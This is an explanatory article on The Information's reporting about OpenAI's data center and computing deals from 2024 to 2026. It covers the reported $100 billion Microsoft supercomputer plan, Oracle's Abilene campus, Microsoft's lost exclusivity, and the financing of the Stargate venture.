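# The Information's reporting on OpenAI's computing contracts and data centers, 2024 to 2025

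## The March 2024 report of a $100 billion Microsoft and OpenAI supercomputer

The Information is a subscription news site in San Francisco that covers the technology industry, largely for its executives and investors. Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded it in 2013. In 2024 and 2025 the site published a series of reports on how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was getting computing power for its models. The reports covered who would build and pay for the data centers and how much electricity they would need. Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati wrote many of them. Gardizy covers cloud computing and digital infrastructure and previously worked at The Boston Globe, according to The Information. Efrati, the co-executive editor, helped launch the site after nine years at the Journal, where, according to The Information, he was the first to report Bernie Madoff's arrest.

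OpenAI needs data centers because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and answering users' questions requires additional chips. Most of these chips are GPUs, processors made mainly by Nvidia. For years OpenAI used Microsoft's GPUs. In 2020 Microsoft disclosed that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, and by March 2023 it had added tens of thousands of newer ones. The Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie said the cost was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to build ‘Stargate’ supercomputer with millions of chips for OpenAI* (2024).

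An AI company seldom builds all this itself. A developer, such as Crusoe, puts up the buildings and leases them to a tenant. The tenant is often a cloud provider, such as Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave, which fills them with chips and rents out the computing power to customers such as OpenAI. Microsoft often puts up the buildings as well. In Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI uses it, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers from satellite images and filings.

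The usual measure of a large data center is its electrical power. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Palo Verde in Arizona, the largest nuclear power station in the United States in March 2024, has a capacity of 3.9 GW, according to Freethink's *OpenAI and Microsoft are reportedly planning a $100B supercomputer*. Some companies report the power that the computers draw (IT power), while others report the total for the whole facility, including cooling and lighting. The developer of a site in Shackelford County, Texas, gives a figure of 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW in total.

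Capacity figures can also refer to power that isn't in use yet. Announced capacity is power that a company says it will build, contracted capacity is power it has signed for, and running capacity is power that computers are already using. In April 2026, the seven US data centers that OpenAI calls Stargate had more than 9 GW planned and 0.6 GW running, all of the latter in Abilene. The plan that Gardizy and Efrati described in March 2024 had not even been announced, and Microsoft and OpenAI were still discussing it.

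### What Gardizy and Efrati reported

On March 29, 2024, The Information reported that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI had been drawing up plans for a U.S. data center project with a supercomputer containing "millions of specialized server chips", citing three people who had taken part in private conversations about the proposal. The cost figure of as much as $100 billion came from one person who had spoken about it to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and another who had seen some of Microsoft's initial cost estimates. Microsoft would likely pay for the project. The executives called the supercomputer Stargate, and it would be the biggest of a series of installations over the following six years.

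Non-subscribers can read about the first two paragraphs of The Information's article before the paywall. Other outlets summarized the rest for the wider public, and the details below come from those summaries.

The companies had divided their supercomputers into five phases and were in the middle of the third, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project*. A smaller fourth-phase machine would follow around 2026, and the Stargate supercomputer was the fifth phase. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, placed the fourth phase in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft already had a campus, and gave its possible cost as $10 billion. Gardizy and Efrati had described Stargate as 100 times more costly than some of the biggest data centers of the day, which implies about $1 billion for one of those. On these figures, each of the last two phases meant a roughly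 tenfold increase in cost.

According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*, the executives had discussed launching the Stargate supercomputer in 2028 and expanding it until 2030, by which time it might need as much as 5 GW. The article also cites a single source as saying that Microsoft's decision to go ahead would also depend on whether OpenAI could significantly improve its AI's capabilities, a condition that most of the coverage left out. According to the Reuters story as carried by NDTV, OpenAI's next major upgrade was due by early 2025, so Microsoft could expect to see some evidence before having to commit most of the money.

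Few other details were settled. The companies had been discussing the project since at least the summer of 2023, but Microsoft had not picked a location or decided whether to use one building or several close together. The chips might come from Nvidia, AMD or Microsoft itself. OpenAI wanted to link them with standard Ethernet cables instead of Nvidia's proprietary InfiniBand. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly planning $100 billion datacenter project* relayed that the design called for more GPUs in each rack than Microsoft was used to, which would require new ways of cooling them. Nuclear power was one option for the electricity.

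A $100 billion budget makes "millions" of chips plausible if that means about two million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in March 2024 that a new B200 GPU would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. At that price, $100 billion would buy between 2.5 and 3.3 million chips, with nothing left for buildings or power. Ten million is unlikely unless Microsoft's own chips turned out to be far cheaper.

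News outlets summarizing The Information's paywalled report disagreed about what its $115 billion figure covered. Tom's Hardware gave "in excess of $115 billion" as the possible cost of the Stargate project, and Bisnow's *Microsoft And OpenAI May Build $100B Supercomputer Campus* also described a $115 billion campus. Data Center Dynamics applied the figure to all the upcoming projects together. That is probably right, since the fifth phase at $100 billion and the fourth at $10 billion already make $110 billion, and the companies still had half of the third to finish. Reuters applied the figure to "the plan", which could mean either, and added that it was more than triple Microsoft's capital spending of the year before.

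Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the report. Frank Shaw, its chief communications officer, told The Information, "We are always planning for the next generation of infrastructure innovations". Quartz published a longer version of the statement, which adds a sentence about Microsoft's record of building AI infrastructure but does not mention Stargate. The statement does not show whether Microsoft had approved the project or only considered it. OpenAI gave no comment.

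### How much weight the report can bear

The accounts of three participants are decent evidence that the talks took place and that figures of this size came up, but not that Microsoft would spend the money, because the reporters said it had not decided to. "Could cost as much as $100 billion" is the upper end of an early estimate, which headlines tend to present as the price.

The sourcing is hard to assess from outside because the sources were anonymous. Gardizy and Efrati's wording leaves open whether the two people behind the cost figure were among the three who described the talks. Freethink assumed they were, which would make three sources in all; otherwise there could have been as many as five. Outsiders also can't tell which company the sources worked for. That matters a little, because someone at OpenAI who wanted Microsoft to commit might have welcomed the publication of the $100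 billion figure, though there is no sign that anyone leaked it for that reason. Readers had to trust that the sources were acting in good faith, relying mostly on the reporters' record.

### Cost per gigawatt

A simple way to compare data center plans is by cost per gigawatt. The Stargate supercomputer, at $100 billion for 5 GW, comes to $20 billion per GW.

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a joint company with a budget of $500 billion over four years. The announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Stargate AI-1*, has no figure for power. Later accounts, such as one by AI Apps, describe the pledge as $500 billion and 10 GW, or $50 billion per GW. Taken at face value, that is two and a half times the price per gigawatt of ten months earlier.

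It almost certainly had not, judging by Epoch AI's estimates for actual sites. *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* projects a capital cost of $37.4 billion for a data center with 988 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI's survey of the US sites lists the same project at 1.4 GW of total facility power.

| Project | Cost | Power | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate supercomputer, as reported in March 2024 | $100 billion | up to 5 GW | $20 billion |
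| Stargate venture, pledge of January 2025 | $500 billion | 10 GW | $50 billion |
| Michigan site, IT power only | $37.4 billion | 0.988 GW | about $38 billion |
| Michigan site, total facility power | $37.4 billion | 1.4 GW | about $27 billion |

The last two rows describe the same building project with the same budget. Counting the power differently changes the cost per GW by more than $10 billion, and nobody has made clear which kind of power the 5 GW or 10 GW figure referred to.

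The 2024 figure may also combine two different stages of the project, since the 5 GW was for the full build-out around 2030, while the $100 billion may have covered only the machine due to open in 2028. None of the outlets that summarized the article states outright that the $100 billion would pay for all 5 GW. If the first stage had been 2 GW, for example, the cost would have been $50 billion per GW, and there would be no gap with the January 2025 pledge. The chips had also not been chosen, so any price estimate in early 2024 was a guess at what hardware would cost four years later.

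The $500 billion figure is also poorly defined. OpenAI described it as money for "new AI infrastructure", which might include power plants or replacement chips for the older halls. So $20 billion and $50 billion per GW are best read as loose bounds. Epoch AI's estimates fall between them under either way of counting.

### What became of the plan

Microsoft did not finance the Stargate supercomputer as Gardizy and Efrati had described it, and its enthusiasm may have been fading before they published. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Poised to Benefit From Stargate JV With Zero Money* (2025) reported that Microsoft was close to investing tens of billions of additional dollars in OpenAI in 2023, but dropped the idea after OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman that November. One of Bloomberg's sources said the upheaval was the reason. This does not contradict the March 2024 report, because investing more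 in OpenAI is a different decision from building data centers that Microsoft would own and could rent to others. The two companies could well have kept planning the data centers after Microsoft dropped the investment. But the dropped investment does suggest that the report's least certain claim was that "Microsoft would likely be responsible for financing" the project.

Then Microsoft slowed its construction more broadly. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CFO’s AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026) cites people who worked with the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that in late 2024 she came to doubt its internal projections and slowed data center spending. That December, Microsoft paused the later phases of its Wisconsin project, the reported site of the fourth-phase machine. Some analysts linked such changes to Microsoft's shifting relationship with OpenAI, according to Fortune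 (2025). OpenAI's contract had required it to get all its cloud capacity from Microsoft through 2030, but it had meanwhile begun renting from Oracle in Abilene.

The name Stargate outlasted the supercomputer plan. The venture announced under that name in January 2025 listed Microsoft as a technology partner but not as an equity funder. Microsoft (2025) announced the same day that it had replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to supply whatever OpenAI needed next. It also approved OpenAI's building additional capacity, mainly for research and training. Asked about Elon Musk's claim that the venture's backers did not have the money, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied, "I'm good for my $80 billion", as Fortune (2025) reported, referring to Microsoft's own spending plan for the year.

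The fourth phase, the easiest part of the report for outsiders to check, fared much better. Microsoft resumed work in Wisconsin and later in 2025 committed another $4 billion, for a total of $7.3 billion, according to Global Construction Review's *Microsoft green lights second phase of “world’s most powerful AI” data centre*. The first building at Mount Pleasant began operating in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates its IT power at 369 MW and its cost at $14.0 billion, which is presumably higher than Microsoft's total because Epoch AI includes the chips. Microsoft owns those chips, and OpenAI is a likely user. The location and year match what Gardizy and Efrati's sources told them two years earlier, and the cost is close.

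Microsoft has since redesigned the rest of the campus around nine more buildings. Epoch AI projects that when those are operating, in the second quarter of 2028, the site will have 2.3 GW of IT power and will have cost $85.7 billion. If the projection is right, Microsoft will after all have paid for something close to the Stargate supercomputer in price and date, on the site of its smaller predecessor. Microsoft would probably be using part of it for its own AI.

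## How OpenAI came to rent from Oracle in Abilene, Texas

When Microsoft's first Wisconsin building opened in April 2026, OpenAI had been running computers in Abilene for about seven months. It rented them from Oracle, a database company that competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. Microsoft once had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud capacity, but gave it up in stages.

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In return, it got a large cut of OpenAI's profits, the use of its technology and the position of sole cloud provider, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Says Microsoft Can’t Keep Up With Its Data Center Plans*. Most of OpenAI's computers were in Microsoft's data centers near Phoenix. The arrangement suited OpenAI when it was young and could not have paid for the computers itself, but OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build.

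### The June 2024 deal

In June 2024 OpenAI arranged to use hundreds of megawatts of capacity at a data center under construction in Abilene. It negotiated directly with Oracle, according to Bisnow. Formally, though, Oracle's customer was Microsoft. Microsoft rented the servers and provided them to OpenAI, so it could still call itself OpenAI's exclusive provider, according to Data Center Dynamics, citing The Information. OpenAI would run Microsoft's Azure cloud software on Oracle's machines, and the deal added to Azure's revenue.

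The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI apparently allowed this. *OpenAI's Space Race*, by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, quotes a passage from The Information in which a person with knowledge of the agreement describes a provision that left OpenAI room for such deals. If that is right, Microsoft's exclusivity guaranteed it a role as intermediary in any transaction, but not full control over where OpenAI's computers would be.

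### The October 2024 report

Gardizy, Efrati and their colleague Aaron Holmes reported in October 2024 that OpenAI no longer planned to rely solely on Microsoft. Soon after OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, Altman and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told some employees that the company would play a greater role in finding its own data centers and chips. Friar had also told some shareholders that Microsoft wasn't supplying computing power fast enough.

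OpenAI was in a hurry partly because of Elon Musk, whose AI company, xAI, had just opened a very large GPU cluster in Memphis that it built in 122 days. Altman worried that Microsoft would not deliver servers quickly enough to keep OpenAI ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*. Bisnow attributed Microsoft's slower pace partly to a fear that investors would punish spending that did not soon bring in revenue.

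The article also reported that OpenAI was negotiating to lease the entire Abilene site, which might have nearly 1 GW of power by mid-2026 and could grow to 2 GW if Oracle found enough electricity. Microsoft planned to give OpenAI about 300,000 of Nvidia's new GB200 chips in Wisconsin and Atlanta by the end of 2025. Altman had asked Microsoft to speed up the Wisconsin site, part of which might open in the second half of that year.

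The sourcing was thinner than for the supercomputer story. In the passages that Siegler quotes, the article cites one person who heard the remarks to employees, one who was involved in Friar's conversation with shareholders, and one who knew the contract. Friar also had a motive to describe Microsoft as slow, since she was explaining to investors why OpenAI should look for its own data centers. But the Wisconsin building opened months later than Altman had hoped, which supports her description for at least that site. Three months after the article, Microsoft announced a change to the exclusivity arrangement.

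### Musk's earlier interest in the site

In January 2025, days after the White House announcement of the Stargate venture, the same three reporters described how Abilene had become available. Musk had talked to Oracle and Crusoe, the developer, about designing a site there for xAI. Its code name was Project Ludicrous, a reference to the film *Spaceballs*. Musk then decided to build his own data center, and Altman "pounced", according to three people who worked on the deal. From June 2024, Oracle and Crusoe developed the site for OpenAI instead. Siegler's *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'* quotes this passage from the article.

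Satellite images fit this account. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing for the first two buildings to May 31, 2024, just before Oracle began working with Crusoe on OpenAI's behalf. That timing would make sense if Crusoe had been clearing the land for another customer, or without a particular customer in mind. Siegler puts xAI's withdrawal in July, after OpenAI's deal, but July may only be when the news became public.

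The article also linked the Oracle partnership to politics. The Information wrote that Altman had two problems at the end of 2024, a shortage of servers from Microsoft and a lawsuit from Musk, who had grown close to Donald Trump. The Stargate venture could help with both, since it put Altman next to the president at the announcement. Siegler suggested that the favor of Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, may have been the real key to the announcement. This may well explain the White House event, but not why OpenAI went to Abilene, because it had made that deal five months before Trump won the election.

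### How Microsoft's exclusive right ended

In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal and announced that OpenAI had made a large new commitment to Azure, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Changes to OpenAI’s Azure Exclusivity on New Cloud Capacity*.

Microsoft said that until 2030 it would keep its access to OpenAI's technology, its share of the revenue and its exclusivity on OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the models into their own software. In Abilene, however, Microsoft stopped being the intermediary, and OpenAI began dealing directly with Oracle.

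Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's future orders lasted nine months. In October 2025, OpenAI published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that Microsoft would no longer have it. The same agreement committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services in return. Under an April 2026 amendment, Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", as Microsoft puts it, and OpenAI's products still generally ship first on Azure.

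### Who pays whom

There are at least five parties between the Texas grid and a ChatGPT user. One is Lancium, an energy company that supplies the land and the electrical connection. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that developers first planned the site for mining cryptocurrency. That plan probably helped Abilene open quickly, because the site already had a substation from 2022. After an expansion in 2024, the substation could supply 200 MW, enough for the first two buildings. The data centers draw mainly on the grid, and a 350 MW gas plant on the site provides backup.

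Crusoe built the eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computers for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*. To pay for them, Crusoe and Blue Owl, an investment firm, raised $15 billion in debt and equity, and JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion in loans, according to TechSpot, citing the Financial Times. The loans are probably part of the $15 billion, in which case JPMorgan provided almost two-thirds of it.

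TechSpot says OpenAI holds the 15-year lease on the campus. That is probably shorthand, since Oracle is Crusoe's tenant and OpenAI is Oracle's customer. The difference matters if a payment is missed, because OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, Oracle pays rent to the owners of the buildings, and the owners use the rent to pay their lenders.

The Financial Times was also the first to report, in May 2025, that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 GB200 chips for the site. Oracle's later figures support the chip count. It delivered 131,000 GPUs in Abilene between June and August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That makes about 200,000 in six months, during which Oracle handed over four buildings. At 50,000 per building, the site's eight buildings would hold 400,000.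 But Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the whole site at only $31.2 billion, so either that estimate is too low or the $40 billion included more than the chips now in Abilene.

If a building is late, Crusoe, Blue Owl and possibly the lenders are the first to lose money. Oracle's principal financial officer, Doug Kehring, told analysts in December 2025 that Oracle starts paying rent only when it receives a finished data center with its utilities (Fortune, 2025). Until then, the owners owe interest on their loans and collect no rent. Oracle also buys its equipment very late in construction, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, so that expensive chips don't sit in a warehouse. Oracle still loses the revenue it would have earned from OpenAI, and OpenAI has to wait for its computers.

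Kehring was describing Oracle's data center leases in general to investors who were nervous about its spending. His remarks do not cover the worst case for Oracle, in which a building is delivered after the customer has left.

### The deadline for the first buildings

Gardizy had reported on that risk. Two people working with Oracle on the project told her that OpenAI could walk away if the data center stayed unfinished for much longer, which could cost Oracle billions of dollars. The Information added that OpenAI was unlikely to do so. The article almost certainly dates from before June 2025, because it describes the data center as empty and Oracle began delivering racks of chips that month.

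The report probably concerned only the first two buildings, because Gardizy gave the data center's size as 17 football fields, or just under a million square feet, while Oracle (2025) gives up to about 4 million square feet for all eight. The loss of billions is plausible even though Oracle pays no rent on unfinished buildings. If OpenAI had left, Oracle could still have owed Crusoe 15 years of rent once the buildings were ready, and it would have needed another customer for any chips it had already bought.

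OpenAI stayed, but it is unclear whether Oracle met the original deadline or OpenAI agreed to extend it, because Oracle's fact sheet doesn't mention a deadline. According to the fact sheet, one building was running by September 23, 2025. Baxtel lists the first two buildings as live that month, but Epoch AI found the second still under construction in a September 26 satellite image and dates its full operation to late December.

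### The expansion that OpenAI turned down

That same month, Oracle and OpenAI announced that they might add another 600 MW next to the campus. On March 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that they had dropped the idea because of financing difficulties and changes in what OpenAI needed.

Within days, Gardizy reported a different sequence of events in The Information. OpenAI had declined the extra space several weeks earlier. Oracle had still planned to go ahead for a different AI customer, according to someone involved in the talks, and had only just decided against it. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, Gardizy reported that OpenAI declined because the expansion site would not have power for about a year, and by then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin.

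The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI's needs could have changed as Gardizy described, and financing trouble could explain why Oracle then gave up on the other customer. Oracle reportedly had more than $100 billion of debt at the time and was spending more cash than it took in. Gardizy added that there had been two decisions, weeks apart, and that OpenAI had made the first.

The account of OpenAI's side is fairly well supported. Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote on X that the company had considered expanding in Abilene "but ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", as O'Brien reported. The claim about Oracle's other customer comes from one anonymous source.

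The argument about chips is weaker than the one about power. Tom's Hardware argued that OpenAI would have been paying for hardware that was a generation old before the buildings opened. But a tenant moving into a new building in 2027 can fill it with new chips, unless the contract specifies the old ones. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI expected to get more useful capacity elsewhere.

On March 9, Oracle called the reports about Abilene "false and incorrect". It said that two buildings were fully operational and that it had completed the leasing for its larger agreement with OpenAI, which covered 4.5 GW across several states. Neither statement addressed whether the companies had dropped the expansion. The next day Oracle said that Abilene was on schedule and that any claim that the planned capacity was delayed was inaccurate.

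Bloomberg's story was about a lease that the companies had never signed, so most of Oracle's denial did not address it. Oracle's claim about the schedule also looks weak, at least against its own earlier dates. In September 2025 the Oracle fact sheet said the remaining seven buildings would be complete in mid-2026, but on March 27, 2026, less than three weeks after the denial, Crusoe (2026) gave the completion date as the end of 2026.

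Oracle may have been right in a narrower sense, if the dates in the contract are later than the ones it gave the public. In an earlier denial, in December 2025, its spokesman Michael Egbert said there were no delays to sites "required to meet our contractual commitments", according to Oladimeji (2025), in *Oracle Denies OpenAI Data Center Delays*.

### Microsoft takes the space

Crusoe now had land and plans for another 600 MW but no tenant. Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about leasing it, according to Bloomberg, because Nvidia wanted to keep out chips from its competitor AMD. Gardizy and Miles Kruppa then reported that Microsoft was in advanced talks for the site and that Meta was also in discussions. The Information estimated that equipping and running the proposed facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

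The reporting about Microsoft was right. On March 27, 2026, Crusoe announced plans to build two more buildings in Abilene for Microsoft, each with 336 MW of IT power, and a 900 MW power plant beside them. Crusoe expects to switch on the first building in mid-2027, which supports Gardizy's point that power there was at least a year away. The lease also supports her argument that demand for AI computing wasn't cooling, since a new tenant took the space three weeks after Bloomberg's story.

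Microsoft's buildings should bring the whole site to about 2.1 GW. That is close to the 2 GW that Gardizy, Holmes and Efrati described in October 2024 as a possible expansion for OpenAI, but OpenAI will instead have 1.2 GW, a little over half.

### How much is running

The 1.2 GW is the total for OpenAI's eight buildings, including cooling. Their computers alone will draw 824 MW, or 103 MW per building.

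| Date | Buildings in use | IT power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Epoch AI estimate |
| Late December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | Epoch AI estimate |
| June 2026 | between 3 and 4 | about 346 MW | Oracle: 42% of capacity delivered |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle: 75% of capacity delivered |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Epoch AI estimate |

The June figure, which comes from Oracle, shows that even counting cooling, the site had only about half of the nearly 1 GW that was forecast in October 2024 for mid-2026. Progress had been slow in the spring. Oracle put the operational capacity at 200 MW on April 22, so the 0.6 GW estimate for that month looks too high. Four more buildings then came into use in less than five months.

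It is unclear whether all eight buildings are now running. Oracle gave no date for the last two when it reported on the first six in September. Epoch AI's November figure assumes that building 8 took as long to finish as building 3. Epoch's estimate for buildings 3 and 4 was slightly early. It had both running by May 23, but Oracle's June figure implies that part of one was still missing then. On November 20 Oracle called the campus "nearly complete", which suggests that some work remained. The safe count for late 2026 is therefore six buildings, with the last two either recently started or close to starting.

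According to Epoch AI, Abilene would be the third-largest known AI data center at 824 MW, after SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis and Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle. With only six buildings, it would be smaller than Meta's 676 MW Prometheus. OpenAI has been using Abilene for its most important work, including training GPT-6 Astra, according to Oracle.

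## Who would own and pay for the Stargate data centers

OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips in Abilene, though the Stargate venture was supposed to make it a part-owner of its data centers. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX presented the venture at the White House on January 21, 2025, as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years". It would start spending $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, took responsibility for the venture's finances and OpenAI for its operations. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) named SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. The only construction then under way was in Abilene, and it had begun before the venture existed.

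### The $19 billion shares

The next day Altman told some colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion, The Information reported in an article by Natasha Mascarenhas and Efrati. OpenAI would effectively hold 40% of the venture, which would act as a kind of extension of OpenAI. The reporters inferred that SoftBank would also hold 40%. The paywalled part of the article put Oracle and MGX's combined contribution at $7 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics.

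The equity totals $45 billion, which leaves $55 billion of the first $100 billion to come from other sources. Much of that would be debt, some of which might eventually trade publicly. The figures are roughly consistent, since paying $19 billion for 40% implies total equity of $47.5 billion. But they cover only the first stage. With the same mix of equity and debt, the full $500 billion would require $225 billion of equity, five times what Altman described.

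Even $19 billion was a lot for OpenAI, which had raised only about $20 billion in its history, part of it in cloud credits, and was thought to be losing money. Musk was therefore right that the backers did not have the money in hand. That is normal for large construction projects, which usually borrow most of what they need, so only the word "immediately" in the announcement was doubtful.

### A stalled company and a spreading name

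Six months later, the venture had not signed any data center deals, The Wall Street Journal reported. Its near-term goal had shrunk to building one small data center in Ohio by the end of 2025. SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about where to build and how much to use land linked to SB Energy, SoftBank's energy and data center company, according to Data Centre Review's *OpenAI/Softbank ‘Stargate’ project stalls, pivots to single Ohio data centre* (2025). The two companies replied that they were advancing projects in several states. But in August, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, acknowledged that long negotiations and decisions about locations had slowed the work, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI ramps up 500bn Stargate AI buildout despite investor concerns* (2025).

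The day after the Journal's story, OpenAI announced that it and Oracle would develop another 4.5 GW of data center capacity under the Stargate name. SoftBank had registered the Stargate trademark but had no part in this project, as Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025) pointed out. OpenAI had already used the name for a project in the United Arab Emirates with a different set of partners.

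In January 2025, OpenAI described Stargate as "a new company". Later that year, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) described it as the company's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included deals with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. By April 2026, OpenAI was calling it an "umbrella for our compute strategy" and had in practice abandoned the joint venture, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*.

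This change explains how the Stargate venture could be stalled while the Stargate data centers were ahead of schedule. In February 2026, Gardizy reported, citing three people involved, that the venture had no staff and was not developing any data centers. Meanwhile, crews were building several Stargate sites that belonged to other companies.

### Why OpenAI could not build alone

The fullest public summary of Gardizy's article in The Information, *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled*, is Wallstreetcn's *A year after the White House press conference* (2026). Within weeks of the White House event, the three main partners disagreed about who would do what. Some executives suggested making Stargate a separate business that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI, and others discussed using it to raise money for chips, but neither idea went ahead.

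OpenAI also tried to build its own data centers. Its employees toured the country looking for sites that could support campuses of 800 MW to 1.2 GW, preferably with plenty of power in 2026 and 2027. Then executives worked out the cost of financing. Lenders care a great deal about whether a data center's tenant will still be paying rent in 15 years, and OpenAI was burning billions of dollars a year. Borrowing would be much cheaper if a safer tenant such as Oracle signed the lease and passed the capacity on to OpenAI. Each percentage point of interest on $10 billion of debt costs $100 million a year, and a gigawatt campus with its chips costs several times $10 billion.

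Summaries of the article differ on whether lenders refused or asked for too much. According to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, lenders weren't willing to back such large projects. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* describes lenders asking for a significant premium. The difference may be small, since a lender with doubts can either decline or set a rate the borrower won't accept.

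Reporting outside The Information supports this explanation well. One of the Financial Times' sources preferred Microsoft to OpenAI as a tenant because Microsoft was "more creditworthy". Katti, whom OpenAI hired from Intel in November 2025 to lead its infrastructure work, called lenders "very conservative" and said this was understandable, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*.

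### Oracle's 4.5 GW and its price

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's Stargate team met Oracle executives including Clay Magouyrk, then head of Oracle's cloud business. They settled on one 4.5 GW agreement covering several campuses, which spread the risk more widely than signing one project at a time. Within about two months, OpenAI had paused its own building plans. Oracle took over campuses that OpenAI had considered developing itself, including the developer Vantage's Wisconsin campus.

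Under an unusual term in the deal, two people told Gardizy, Oracle and OpenAI share the extra cost if the project runs late or over budget, and share the savings if it costs less than planned. Oracle's better credit made the borrowing cheaper, but OpenAI still carries some of the construction risk at data centers it will not own.

Public figures for the price seem to conflict. In July 2025, reports put it at $30 billion a year, as in ETCentric's *OpenAI and Oracle Confirm $30B Annual Data Center Contract*. That September, the Journal reported a total of $300 billion over about five years, which averages about $60 billion a year. OpenAI (2025) then put the total at more than $300 billion over the next five years.

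The lower figure most likely reflects a half-finished build-out. Data Centre Review says OpenAI will pay more than $30 billion a year "within three years", or by about mid-2028, but Epoch AI does not expect Oracle's new sites to be complete until the end of that year. If the full 4.5 GW costs $60 billion a year, $30 billion would pay for half of it.

Construction costs also suggest that $30 billion a year is too little for the whole 4.5 GW. Over five years, those payments would total about $33 billion per GW. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's Michigan site costs $27 billion to $38 billion per GW. At that cost, Oracle would have almost nothing left for electricity and interest, let alone profit.

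The timing still does not quite fit. If OpenAI's payments only reach $30 billion a year in 2028, it would have to pay around $100 billion a year after that to reach a total of $300 billion by September 2030. The five years may start later than OpenAI's wording implies, or the total may include Abilene, but these are guesses because OpenAI's announcement has no payment schedule.

### The compromise in Milam County

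In early 2025, OpenAI's employees drew up plans for a 1 GW campus in Milam County, Texas, northeast of Austin. OpenAI shelved the project during the Oracle talks and lost its general contractor because of the delay. After the Oracle deal, the employees hoped to revive their own building plans with the Milam County campus.

OpenAI wanted the Milam County site to be the first data center it built itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. In September and October 2025, the Stargate team made several trips to Japan to negotiate with SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son, including one session that lasted many hours. OpenAI had announced Milam County as a Stargate site on September 23, so it seems to have publicized the project before settling who would own it.

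SB Energy ended up owning and developing the campus, while OpenAI got a long-term lease and control of the design. That control covers the racks, the cooling and power equipment, and how the chips connect into clusters. This gave OpenAI a say in most of the technical decisions it cared about without financing the building directly, though it and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026.

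The lease may not be final. On December 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to lease a 1.2 GW SB Energy site near Austin and install about 300 MW of its own Jalapeno chips there (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*). Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The size, landlord and location match those of the Milam County site. If it is the same site, the "long-term lease" of 2025 may have been a preliminary agreement, or the new talks may concern particular buildings. Installing OpenAI's chips would also complicate ownership of the hardware, which Epoch AI had expected SoftBank to own.

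SoftBank may want to build more in the area. Entities tied to it have bought 4,709 acres in Milam County but have not said why, according to The Real Deal's *SoftBank tied to detail-sparse land purchase in Milam County* (2026).

### OpenAI's case for renting

OpenAI presents its reliance on partners as a sensible way to grow. In an interview with Lessin at Davos in January 2026, Friar said it keeps the company's balance sheet light, and left open whether OpenAI would build for itself in three years. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), an OpenAI post, argues that financing and partnerships may change as long as capacity arrives on time and at scale.

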